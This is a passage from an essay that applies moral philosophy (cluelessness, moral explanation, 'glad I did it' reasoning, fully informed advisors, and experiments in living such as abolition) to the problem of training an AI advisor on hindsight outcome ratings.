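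Greaves replies that the right decision depends on expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so their effects on expected value cancel out exactly. Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no evidence to separate them, and that this principle can produce contradictory probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give "red" a probability of one half, if the options are "red" and "not red", or a much lower one, if red is one of many colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails but argues that some restricted version must be sound, since the statistics behind medical trials depend on one.

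If she is right about these cases, which she calls simple, a developer loses nothing on average by ending the hindsight horizon after a year. In her complex cases, which are more troubling, there are real reasons to expect large unseen effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. For example, charity evaluators recommend bednets against malaria because they save young children's lives. Saving children also changes the size of future populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These possible good and bad effects aren't symmetrical, so they won't necessarily cancel out.

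An AI assistant could turn a simple case into a complex one. One woman's disclosure of an affair has no predictable effect on the next century. But if the assistant advises a million people to disclose theirs, it might make couples more honest but might also break up many families that would have recovered. Both effects would be systematic and could continue past any hindsight horizon. Greaves considers the possibility that a rational person facing a complex case should hold a set of probability estimates that disagree about which act is better. A training reward has to be one number, so a developer would have to pick one of these estimates.

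Philosophers have given Lenman other answers. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consequentialism and cluelessness*, argues that what fundamentally matters doesn't depend on whether anyone can reliably track it. Both replies may save the theory, but neither gives a developer a label for outcomes in the year 2200. Others think the difficulty is greater than Greaves allows. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, questions whether there is any definite fact about what would have happened after an act that nobody performed.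 The second step of the argument about the affair assumed such a fact. One solution Hájek considers is to count only short-term consequences described in fairly general terms, which are the ones a developer can record.

### The cat and the proton

So far the bridge premise has come from outside the data. The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the classic argument against treating events as evidence for a moral principle in *Ethics and observation* (1977). If events could be such evidence, a developer might hope to learn the premise from outcomes too.

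Harman imagines that you round a corner and see some young hoodlums set fire to a cat. You see at once that this is wrong. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber may think just as immediately, "There goes a proton." Both reactions depend on what the observer already believes, but Harman argues that they have different kinds of explanation. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a real proton, which caused the trail. The fire, the cat and your moral upbringing explain your thought that the act is wrong. Whether it really is wrong seems to make no difference to whether you would think so.

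Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. In his best-known example, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) summarises, Hitler instigated the Holocaust because he was morally depraved. Harman could answer that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain what he did and that their depravity adds nothing to the explanation. Sturgeon responds that having those beliefs and desires is what made Hitler depraved, so the two explanations don't compete. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare make a similar point with a pigeon pecking at a crimson dot. The dot's crimson colour was enough to make the pigeon peck, but that doesn't make its redness irrelevant.

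Sturgeon also offers a test for whether a fact matters to a belief, which is covered in another handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sturgeon, “Moral Explanations”*. The test is whether people would still have held the belief if the fact had been different. Setting fire to the cat would not be wrong only if something else about the scene were different, such as the "cat" being a stuffed toy. You would then not have judged the act wrong, so your judgment does depend on whether the act was wrong.

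The test succeeds because it changes the scene while keeping the moral standard fixed. It usefully shows that a person with sound standards will notice when the morally important facts change. But a developer who doesn't know which standard is sound needs a test that keeps the scene fixed and changes the standard. A person brought up to think animals don't matter would see the same flames and feel no objection. Sturgeon concedes that a false moral theory will produce false moral observations, and adds that false scientific theories do the same. That is fair, but physicists who disagree about protons expect different readings from their instruments, while two people who disagree about whether the affair was wrong may expect exactly the same events over the year.

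Peter Railton's example of a society whose injustice leads to discontent and revolution suggests that wrongs can have visible effects. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, objects that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the best explanation of the world. The MIT slides give a different objection to Harman's argument, which is that a claim can have evidence in its favour without explaining that evidence. For example, staying out in the sun today is evidence of sunburn tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunburn doesn't explain why someone stayed out today.

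### What a label measures on each view

The meaning of an outcome label depends on which positions someone takes in two separate disputes. Consequentialists and defenders of duty-based ethics disagree about which acts are right. Naturalists, non-naturalists and anti-realists disagree about what moral claims refer to, if anything. A person can combine most positions in one dispute with most positions in the other.

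| View | What it holds | What an outcome label measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | The goodness of consequences decides what is right | Part of what makes the act right or wrong, up to the hindsight horizon |
| Duty-based ethics | Some acts, such as betraying a friend, can be wrong even if they have the best consequences | Some facts that duties mention, such as who suffered |
| Moral naturalism | Moral facts are part of the natural world and can have effects | Possibly the moral fact itself or its effects, if the developer has chosen the right thing to measure |
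| Anti-realism | There are no moral facts | Facts that people's moral attitudes respond to |
| Robust non-naturalism | Moral facts exist, are not natural facts and cause nothing | Natural facts whose moral importance has to be known in some other way |

The label is most informative for a consequentialist, but even she must say what makes a year good before she can score it. The label can also matter a great deal on a duty-based view. Someone who believes in a duty not to harm people needs to know what harms them. Later evidence could also show whether the woman promised to keep the secret.

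Naturalists, who hold that rightness is some natural property, are the most likely to hope that outcomes could measure it directly. Harman eventually rejected scepticism and identified moral properties with certain describable ones. But naturalism alone doesn't settle which property rightness is, and a developer who picks user satisfaction has made a moral choice that the data can't confirm.

Under anti-realism, what a moral label can show depends on how extreme the view is. Harman describes an extreme nihilism on which nothing is ever right or wrong, so no moral label could be correct. On moderate nihilism, moral judgments express feelings or work like commands. A hindsight judgment then records a real attitude, which a developer can predict accurately, but the judgment can be accurate only about the person who holds that attitude.

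Robust non-naturalists separate events from moral facts most sharply. If moral facts cause nothing, they can't be why a friendship ends or a friend gives thanks. Huemer, in *Moral Knowledge*, accepts that observation can't reveal moral properties and holds that we know about them through intuition. He starts from the general principle that it is reasonable to assume things are as they appear unless there is reason for doubt. On this view, a judge who reads about what happened over the year and finds that the advice now seems wrong has some evidence that it was. The evidence is how the advice seems to the judge, and the events only prompted that impression.

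### Evidence about the facts and evidence about the standard

Despite these disagreements, if disclosures like the woman's usually end in violence, that is a reason for caution on almost every moral view outside extreme nihilism. Outcomes are good evidence of such morally relevant facts, and learning those facts can change people's verdicts without changing their principles. Evidence about which principles are correct is much harder to get.

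Probability theory shows why. Suppose a developer gives equal credence to two standards. One counts only suffering, and the other also counts deception that nobody notices. Let E be the report that the friend never found out and lived happily. By Bayes' rule, the odds after learning E are:

new odds = old odds × P(E if the first standard is correct) / P(E if the second is correct)

The friend's chance of a happy life doesn't depend on which standard is correct, so the two probabilities are equal and the odds stay at one to one, however many such reports there are. On Railton's view, the probabilities might differ. If discontent is 60% likely under a standard that condemns some arrangement as unjust and 30% likely under a rival standard, then discontent shifts the odds to two to one in favor of the first. But the rival's defenders can usually explain the discontent by poverty or anger, which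 they also predicted, and then the probabilities are equal again.

Harman describes another way to test a principle, which is to compare it with people's moral sense about imagined cases. The principle that a doctor should save five people over one looks right in an emergency room with too few staff, but wrong when the five need organs and the only donor is a healthy man in for routine tests. Nobody has to act out the cases, so a simulated year works as well for this purpose as a real one, provided the judge understands it equally well. Waiting gives the judge better facts, but it improves the moral standard only if living through events teaches people something that a description can't. That is the hope behind "experiments in living", the idea that communities can test a moral outlook by trying it.

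A changed verdict would then be evidence only if the person had come to see something that was true all along. Over the year, the woman may instead have gained new friends, new loyalties and reasons to be content with how her life went. As the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has argued, people can reasonably be glad of a choice they should not have made.

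## When the choice changes the person who later judges it

A choice can change what a person cares about, and she then judges the choice by her new values. Her verdict can be well informed and reasonable and still be poor evidence that she chose well. If a developer rewards advice for how glad people are about the lives they ended up with, training will favour whatever advice produces the most contented judges. Asking how a person would have felt after each option removes part of this bias. But the people she would become under two different options can know all the same facts and still disagree, and more information won't settle which of them to trust.

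Suppose the woman doesn't tell her friend about his partner's affair. The partner ends the affair, and two years later the couple have a daughter. When the friend learns what happened, he says he is glad nobody told him, because otherwise he wouldn't have his daughter. He isn't mistaken about anything, and few people would call him unreasonable. But if the woman had told him, he might have left, had a son with someone else and been just as glad that she did.

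### Glad of a bad choice

Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) starts from an everyday way of making decisions. One evening she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day that she had, and concluded that she should work. She uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to the alternative, whatever one's mood.

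Suppose a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. She knows motherhood will be hard at her age and will make it much harder to get a good education. She also knows she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, so she concludes she should conceive now. Her argument has the same form as the one about the paper, but it seems clearly bad.

Harman considers the girl's later gladness reasonable, so the explanation can't be that it would be a mistake. The young mother isn't confused about anything. She can accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much, and still prefer the world with her son in it. Harman agrees that gladness is sometimes mistaken. Her examples are people whom a drug makes happy with terrible decisions, and an explorer whose expedition turns up misleading evidence of an important discovery.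 Claude users who still approved of advice after acting on false beliefs were in much the same position as the explorer.

Harman then identifies a principle that would make the girl's argument work and calls it *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it in the future and that she will be no worse placed then to know the facts or judge what matters. Some philosophers defend a similar principle for beliefs, under which a person in effect treats her future self as an expert. If a woman knows that tomorrow she will reasonably be 80% confident of something, and that she won't have lost any evidence, she should be 80% confident today.

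Harman argues that the reason for deferring to a later self's beliefs doesn't carry over to desires. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, so it makes sense to defer to a later self who is at least as well placed to find it. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, and that changes.

The girl who has decided to conceive is therefore a counterexample. She can predict that she will reasonably prefer having conceived, but she shouldn't prefer it now, because she doesn't yet have a child to love. The choice itself creates the attachment that will make her later preference reasonable.

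Harman's other counterexample is more contested. Parents decide not to treat their baby's deafness, and twenty years later they love their deaf child as the person she has become. Harman thinks they should have chosen the treatment because deafness rules out more than it makes possible, a claim that many deaf people and some philosophers reject. The teenage mother's case is enough on its own to refute Reflection for Desires. Harman needs the deafness case for a stronger conclusion, that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. The teenage mother's case can't support that conclusion because waiting would not have been better for the son she has.

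### When gladness is still evidence

Later gladness can still be evidence that a choice was right. In the example of the paper, the fact that made Harman glad (things went better because she worked) was also the reason she should have worked. She thinks this is typical, so expecting to be glad about a choice is usually a good reason to believe it is right. Her exceptions include gladness that is unreasonable, or that comes from misleading evidence, love for someone, or being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Better information would correct the misleading evidence, but love and identity can affect the judgment even of someone who knows everything.

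A developer can't observe which kind of gladness lies behind a high rating, but can ask the rater. In a later paper, *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) recommends probing the reasons people give when they say that a choice made their lives better. If a mother's main reason is that she wouldn't otherwise have her son, her testimony is weak evidence that motherhood was the better path. She deserves more trust if she has weighed what motherhood gave her, what she gave up for it and what the alternative would have been like.

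Harman imagines a woman who had a child as a teenager. She loves her son and wouldn't change anything, but she also says she should not have done it and doesn't recommend it to anyone. A survey could separate these attitudes by asking people whether they are glad of their choice, then what they would advise a stranger facing the same decision. Only the second answer would be much use as a label for advice. Many people will give the same answer to both questions, though, because they assume that a choice they are glad of must have been a good one. Harman thinks this assumption is common.

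Preferences can also shift just because time passes. In a case that Harman takes from Derek Parfit, a patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday he should prefer the Sunday operation. But if he wakes on Sunday unable to remember whether he has had an operation, he will hope that he had the worse one on Saturday, because then it would be over. Harman does not consider this shift irrational.

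The same thing could happen with a hindsight horizon of one year. Suppose telling the friend causes a terrible row in the first month, and keeping quiet causes a milder one in the third year, when he finds out. After a year, the terrible row would be over and the milder one would still lie ahead. A woman comparing the options then might favour telling him for that reason alone.

### The clown's broken legs

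Telling the friend changes his life more than the woman's, so she is partly choosing for someone else. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) examines such choices, mainly through decisions parents make for their children. Parents often defend a decision, such as insisting on piano lessons, by predicting that the child will one day be glad of it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described such decisions as a wager that the child will come to see that they were wise.

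Howard tests the defence on a story from the writer A. J. Liebling about an old clown of the Fratellini circus family. Explaining on French television why there were so few good young clowns, the clown said that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks, as nearly everyone would, that the father had no right to do this even if he had correctly predicted his son's gratitude.

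John Rawls imagined a similar case, in which a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another, and the patient then sincerely endorses both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls held that the endorsement does nothing to justify the treatment. Howard agrees that a treatment can't justify itself by implanting approval, but thinks Rawls draws his conclusion too quickly. He points out that all our values have causes, and that a pianist's love of music isn't suspect just because lessons produced it.

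According to Howard, the father went wrong by considering only one future, when he should also have asked how his son would feel with his legs intact. In her version of the test, a person may act on someone's behalf if he can reasonably predict that the other will reasonably be glad, and reasonably suppose that the other would have regretted the alternative. The table shows what this comparison supports in her examples.

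| Attitude after option A | Attitude after option B | What the comparison supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad | Regretful | A | Working on the paper (A) or not (B) |
| Glad | Glad | Neither | Leaving a baby deaf (A) or choosing a cochlear implant (B) |
| Regretful | Regretful | Neither | Going to school (A) or staying at home (B), for a boy in a children's book who always wishes he were in the other place |
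| Glad, but perhaps only from making the best of few options | Glad | B | Breaking the clown's legs (A) or not (B) |

Howard thinks that if the parents of the deaf baby would later be glad of either choice, they have to keep deliberating on other grounds rather than conclude that both options are fine. She points out that this also happens in small decisions. Someone who can either work on a paper or catch up with an old friend will probably be glad either way, so their gladness doesn't identify the better option unless we know how they would have felt about the other one.

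Harman treats gladness about one option as a reason that other facts can defeat, while Howard thinks that, taken alone, it is no reason at all. Howard's position suits training data better, because a developer normally has ratings only of the option each person took and seldom knows the facts that would defeat those ratings.

In 2009, Harman raised a doubt about a test like Howard's. Love can make people reasonably glad of a wrong choice, so perhaps some experiences can make them reasonably regret a right one. If such *reasonable aversions* exist, a person could be glad after choosing wrongly and regretful after choosing rightly, and the test would support the wrong option. She considered torture as a possible source of such aversions but couldn't find a convincing case and left the question open.

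### Four ratings from two later selves

Suppose a developer could interview the woman ten years later in both futures, and she knew exactly what had happened in each. In one future, she told her friend and lost the friendship, and she has come to value candour above almost everything. In the other, she kept quiet, and she is now godmother to the couple's daughter and looks back kindly on most things. Each version of her rates both telling him and keeping quiet out of ten.

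| Judge | Rating of telling him | Rating of keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| The woman who told him | 6 | 1 |
| The woman who kept quiet | 7 | 9 |

If the developer rewards advice by people's ratings of their own lives, only the 6 and the 9 count, and the policy learns to recommend silence. The three-point gap mixes a change of option with a change of judge:

9 − 6 = (1 − 6) + (9 − 1) = −5 + 8 = 3

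The woman who told him would rate silence five points lower than telling. Silence still earns a higher reward, because it would have turned her into someone who rates it eight points higher than she does. In the extreme case, the woman who told him might rate both options 5, and the woman who kept quiet might rate both 8. The policy would still learn to recommend silence, even though neither woman would see any difference between the options.

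This particular bias disappears if each judge compares the two options and the developer uses only the difference. In the extreme case, both differences are zero. The pairwise hindsight ratings in the shopping experiments avoid the bias too, but the customer's needs were fixed in those experiments, so one judge was enough. In this case, the woman who told him prefers telling by five points, and the woman who kept quiet prefers silence by two.

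A developer could average the two judges' scores. Telling him then scores (6 + 7)/2 = 6.5 and keeping quiet scores (1 + 9)/2 = 5, which reverses the original verdict. But if the woman who told him disliked extreme scores and gave silence a 5 instead of a 1, silence would average 7 and score higher than telling him, even though she would still think that telling him was right. Averaging assumes that a point means the same to both women, and their answers don't show that it does.

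Averaging can also make the effect of attachment worse. Harman describes a woman called Mary who has four children, a career she enjoys and barely enough money. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has one anyway, she will love it, and the thought of its not existing will be unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be quietly content with a sensible decision. With invented numbers, her ratings might look like this:

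| Judge | Rating of having a fifth child | Rating of stopping at four |
|---|---|---|
| Mary with five children | 10 | 0 |
| Mary with four children | 5 | 7 |

A fifth child comes out ahead by 10 to 7 on the own-life ratings and by 7.5 to 3.5 on the averages. The margin is wider on the averages because love makes Mary's comparison lopsided as well as raising her rating of her own life. Harman thinks that prudence doesn't stir the same passion as love, and that the strength of a later preference is therefore a poor guide to whether someone should act on it.

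Howard avoids this problem by not comparing how glad the two selves are. A choice that changes someone's values also changes what makes them glad, so Howard asks only whether each self would reasonably approve. Both Marys would, so the test would give no verdict. That is better than recommending a fifth child, but it leaves a developer without a reward for many of the largest decisions in people's lives, because people often come to accept whichever choice they made.

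Nobody can collect all four ratings from real people. A woman who told her friend can rate that choice and guess about the other, but the woman she would have become by keeping quiet never exists. Howard suggests that parents can predict a child's attitudes from the testimony of people who have lived through something similar. A developer could likewise ask women who kept quiet about an affair, though they may have been more cautious to begin with. A model could simulate the missing woman, but her ratings would depend on the model's predictions of how silence changes a person. The friend and the partner also have two possible later selves each, so one piece of advice has six possible judges.

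### Making the best of fewer options

The clown differs from the deaf child in the last row of Howard's examples because the clown's gladness may be an *adaptive preference*, a preference formed by adjusting to limited options. As Howard explains, Jon Elster defines the term only by how the preference arose. A person's options shrink, and without noticing it she comes to prefer something she can still have over things now out of reach. Martha Nussbaum also requires that the thing she comes to prefer really is worse.

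Howard uses Elster's version because it can persuade the father. The father believes that clowning is the best profession in the world, so he would reject any argument that his son's life is worse. But even he must admit that breaking the boy's legs leaves the boy with far fewer possible lives. He therefore can't tell whether his son's future gratitude will reflect the value of clowning or the need to cope. If he leaves the boy's legs alone, he has no such reason to doubt his son's future gladness.

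According to Howard, the mother of a deaf baby doesn't have to make the same admission. She can reasonably hold that a deaf child can pursue as wide a range of worthwhile lives as a child with an implant, and that many of the obstacles come from how society treats deaf people. Someone who thinks deafness itself closes off important possibilities will see the two cases as more alike. The disagreement is about what counts as a loss of options, and asking happy deaf adults whether they are glad won't resolve it.

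A developer can use Elster's definition to check whether to discount someone's later approval. Suppose the friend gave up his job, depends on his partner's income and says he is glad that nobody told him about the affair. His lack of alternatives is a reason to discount what he says. However, people also narrow their options when they marry, have children or practise the piano for six hours a day, and their later gladness isn't always a way of coping. A training rule that discounted all contentment after a loss of options would push an assistant towards advising people against commitments.

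Nussbaum's definition handles these cases better, because it depends on whether the person has settled for something worse. But to apply it, developers must already know which lives are worse, and the hindsight ratings were supposed to help them learn that.

### Asking a self who knows everything

If neither later self is a neutral judge, one solution is to imagine a judge who knows both lives. In a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) uses such a judge to define what is good for a person. He imagines that an actual person, A, gains complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect reasoning about means and ends. Railton calls the result A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position.

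Railton's example is Lonnie, a miserable traveller who craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this and would want him to drink clear fluids. We have to ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie, because the two have different needs. A LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self has no wish to do so because she already knows.

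Lonnie can also learn without an advisor. By chance he drinks some 7-Up and feels better, and after several trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Later feedback works best in cases like this, where the results are quick, the situation recurs, and Lonnie wants to feel well both before and after he drinks. But Railton warns that what people want can be arbitrarily far from their interests, and that many people never discover some of their most basic interests. The woman, by contrast, faces her decision once, waits years for the results, and may have different values by the time they arrive.

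Railton's definition also covers only what is good for a person, and he treats moral rightness separately. An advisor who wanted the best for the woman might tell her to keep quiet even if she owed her friend the truth.

A fully informed self would be a third judge in the table of ratings, but Connie Rosati doubts that anyone could fill that role. Her example, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, is a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life from the inside, a person needs the character that goes with it, whereas someone tasting two flavours of ice cream keeps the same palate throughout. A judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change character from one to the other, and would have no stable personality with which to prefer one of them.

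Rosati also asks why anyone should care what such an advisor wants. To understand how a tactless remark feels to other people, the advisor would need empathy. A person without empathy might care as little about the advisor's wishes as someone who hates chocolate cares about the tastes of an imaginary self who loves it. This objection is weaker for moral questions, since a lack of empathy may be what is wrong with the person's own judgment. Norlin answers the objection about character by arguing that Rosati hasn't shown that such an advisor is impossible. It might also be enough for the advisor to know everything she can know, rather than everything there is to know.

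Sobel (1994) calls the approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. According to crazy88's post, he argues in part that a person's outlook changes over time, so she would have a different fully informed self at each stage of her life, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Sobel also considers how one self could learn what very different lives are like. She would have to live one life, forget it so that it didn't bias her experience of the next, and recover all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life of quiet loyalty is different from having lived it, especially for someone who has since become a champion of candour. Her final comparison would still depend on her outlook when the memories came back. Sobel adds that the process might drive her mad, or make ordinary life look so poor that she thought her actual self would be better off dead.

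*Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong outline of Sobel's argument, replies that Sobel demands a judge who never makes mistakes. People make rough comparisons between lives all the time, and two lives may sometimes have no exact ranking. This is a good reply for a developer, who needs a usable judge rather than a definition of the good. It doesn't help when the judge has perfect information about both lives and the answer still depends on what she values.

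Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that his information allows but doesn't require, and who then wants his actual self to convert. The actual self has no obvious reason to obey. Shemmer also points out that knowledge doesn't guarantee goodwill, since a fully informed self might want leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the definition of a person's good circular, because being benevolent means promoting someone's good.

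A fully informed judge is useful even if she could never exist, because any problem she would still have is one that more information can't cure. By that test, the reasons for distrusting a later verdict look like this:

| Why a later verdict may mislead | Does more information cure it? |
|---|---|
| The judge has false beliefs about what happened | Yes, if she accepts the evidence |
| She doesn't know how the other option would have gone | Partly; comparable cases and testimony give an estimate |
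| She has adjusted to having few options | Partly; her history can cast doubt on the preference, but it doesn't show what she would otherwise have wanted |
| She loves someone who exists because of the choice | No; she can know that the alternative was better and still be glad |
| The two later selves have different values | No; they can agree on every fact |

### Who should compare the two lives

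One proposal is to let the later selves vote. Crazy88's post discusses it in connection with *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an advanced AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. To find out what one person would want, the AI would simulate versions of her who had developed along different paths. These versions would vote and trade concessions in a parliament. The woman who told her friend might agree to keep quiet about a brief affair in return for disclosing a long one.

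A parliament doesn't require any one member to have lived both lives, so it avoids the problem with amnesia, but somebody has to decide who gets a seat. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, one reader imagines a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and enthusiastic about it. The reader doesn't want that enthusiasm to count as a reason for giving him the drug. Most people would agree, but to exclude the addict they need a standard for telling corrupted values from improved ones. Another commenter asks why a vote should settle disagreements within one person when people don't accept a vote as the final answer to their disagreements with each other.

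The reader's solution is to let his present values judge the possible futures. In the case of the affair, a developer would show the woman an accurate account of both possible decades before she decides, and reward the advice according to her comparison. She doesn't yet have a goddaughter or a circle of outspoken new friends, so the attachments that worry Harman couldn't sway her. Advice that produces contented people would also lose its advantage, because the same person would judge both options. The comparison would still depend on how well anyone could predict the two decades.

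A person's present values may also be the ones that need correcting. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a man who will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. Whatever he prefers today, he will later rank the life he chose below the alternative. It would be odd to call that life a success just because he preferred it beforehand.

A developer who always relies on the earlier judge also discards whatever people learn from experience. But such learning is hard to tell apart from a mere change of values. The woman who kept quiet would probably say she had grown wiser about loyalty, and the woman who told him would say the same about candour.

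## Moral history as a source of evidence and labels

Societies change their moral views too, and many people live through these changes, argue about them and sometimes reverse them. John Stuart Mill, John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson have argued that people can test moral beliefs by acting on them and seeing what happens. The abolition of slavery in the British colonies partly supports this. It undermined several factual claims that slavery's defenders relied on, and probably changed how people saw those they had enslaved, but the results alone could not show that slavery was wrong. Training an AI to agree with later opinion requires the stronger assumption that later opinion is better. ProgressGym, a 2024 project that trained models on nine centuries of text, built this assumption into its scoring.

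### Testing a way of life by living it

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should leave room for "experiments of living" that don't injure others. He wrote that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically", in a passage Lee reproduces in *Experiments in Living*. His argument was partly about evidence. People who recommend traditional morality know how its rules have worked for them, but Mill thought their experience might be too narrow, or they might have misread it, as Swan explains in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry* (2007).

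Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, used Mill's life as her main example in a 1991 article, which Schliesser (2024) discusses in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*. Mill grew up on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that only the quantity of pleasure matters. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and realised he would not. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover, and he later argued that some pleasures are higher than others. Anderson treats this as a test that Bentham's theory failed. But the test had only one subject, Mill, who also judged the result, and the poetry had changed him, much as ten years of candour or silence would change the woman in the affair example.

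Dewey, an American philosopher who died in 1952, extended the idea to all value judgments. As Anderson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he saw a value judgment as a hypothesis that acting in a certain way will have certain consequences and that people will value them. Her rough summary is "try it, you'll like it". In one of her examples, a woman discovers that ice cream gives her stomach ache. She considers giving it up, taking pills or buying a lactose-free kind, and judges the lactose-free kind best. If she then dislikes the taste or still feels ill, she learns that her judgment was wrong.

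The standard objection is that this tests only the means. The woman already wanted dessert without pain, and she only learned from experience how to get it. Dewey replied that people don't fix their ends before they look at the means. For example, someone walking to a lake finds a ditch in the way. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, and a hungry-looking bear is on the far side, so she decides she doesn't much want to reach the lake. Learning what an end requires and what follows from it has changed how much she values it. Dewey accepted that she has to take some values for granted at the time, such as avoiding injury, but thought she could examine those another time.

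This shows that experience can change people's ends, but not that it improves them. A fourteen-year-old who has a baby can also say that she tried it and liked it, but that doesn't show she chose well. As safeguards, Dewey asked people to consider the consequences for everyone and whether they could approve of the kind of person who has a given desire. Both are sensible, but they rely on the moral standards that the test was supposed to check. Dewey may not have minded this. According to *Dewey's moral philosophy* (Welchman, 2010), he thought value judgments could be true or false in a practical sense, but did not conclude that there are special moral facts for them to describe.

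### What emancipation tested

Anderson's main historical case is abolition. Britain ended its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law against slavery in its colonies in 1833, though an "apprenticeship" system kept freed people working for their former owners until 1838. People at the time saw the change as a test. In April 1853, a Westminster Review article about economic distress in Jamaica called emancipation a "great philanthropic experiment".

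Fuerstein, in *Democratic Experiments*, summarises what Anderson thinks the experiment tested. Before emancipation, many people assumed that slaves would do no more work than they needed to survive unless somebody forced them. Written out in full, the argument against freeing them was roughly:

1. Without force, freed people will work only enough to survive.
2. If they do, the economy that social progress depends on will fail.
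3. Preventing such a failure justifies keeping people enslaved.
4. So they should remain enslaved.

Experience counted against the first two steps. In Anderson's account, economic incentives proved enough to get the work done. As industry grew, prosperity depended less on the kind of farm work slaves had done.

The evidence on emancipation's economic effects was hard to interpret. Jamaica's sugar output fell after emancipation, and many freed people left the plantations to farm for themselves. Planters blamed idleness, but people who left to grow food for their families and the local market were still working. In 1846, Britain also began removing the tariffs that protected its colonies' sugar, so free labour can't explain the whole decline. Predictions about "the economy" were so vague that each side could find figures to support its view.

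Economic results could not refute the third step, because owning people would have been no more acceptable if they had all chosen to work half as much once freed. Fuerstein agrees that slavery's economic inferiority doesn't make it morally inferior. But he points out that the economic prediction rested on the belief that black people were naturally lazy and wanted nothing beyond subsistence. When freed people worked for themselves and for wages, they gave others a reason to think that slavery had produced the behaviour its defenders used to justify it. People who had denied that black workers were moral agents like themselves then had to find a new argument or change their minds.

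Freed people also influenced what the experiment tested. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all tried systems of free labour after slavery. Many white abolitionists had worked out from first principles what freedom required. Anderson argues that freed people who contested the terms of their work won more freedom than this reasoning would have given them, and partly corrected racist beliefs. She concludes that moral biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can help design an experiment and interpret the results.

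Knowing the facts did not always change people's minds. John Newton, who captained slave ships before he became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace", saw what happened on the ships but had no moral scruples about the trade while he worked in it. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He published his regrets in 1788, more than thirty years after his last slaving voyage. A developer who asked him for a hindsight judgment after one year or ten would probably have recorded approval.

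### Learning through feeling

Fuerstein adds to Anderson's account the idea that experience educates people's emotions as well as informing them, which would make Newton's case easier to understand. He argues that people's feelings about others depend on the relationships their society allows. Slavery allowed white people only shallow and degrading relationships with black people, and those relationships made it easier to disregard what slavery did.

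Fuerstein's main modern example is same-sex marriage in the United States. Opponents predicted dire consequences, but the evidence contradicted their predictions. Heterosexual Americans also came to know openly gay couples as neighbours, colleagues and fellow parents. Fuerstein thinks this gave them a more accurate and sympathetic picture of other people's lives. He cites research in which friendships between members of different groups reduced anxiety and prejudice.

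If he is right, discussion can't replace the experience, because people bring to any debate the feelings that current arrangements have given them, and they respond to imaginary cases with the same feelings. This is a reason to think a judge can learn something from a real delay that it can't learn from simulated hindsight. For example, someone who reads an account of a year with gay neighbours doesn't form the friendships that could come from living near them for a year.

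One worry is that bad arrangements also shape people's feelings. Fuerstein imagines a movement that makes racial segregation worse. The new arrangements would dehumanise black people further, which might lead white people to see those arrangements as more just. He replies that in a democracy the people who suffer most can usually recognise the injustice, recruit allies and make trouble, so bad changes tend not to last. Good changes tend to last because they bring people together and weaken mistaken objections.

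This reply depends on victims having enough power to complain, and Fuerstein admits that no institutions can guarantee the result. It gives little protection to animals, small children or people not yet born. Sympathy can also be a poor guide when someone spends more time with one party than another. In the version of the affair where the woman keeps quiet and becomes godmother to the couple's daughter, she sees far more of the partner than she otherwise would. She may come to understand his reasons for the affair, but that wouldn't show that her friend was better off not knowing.

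### Experiments that may themselves be wrong

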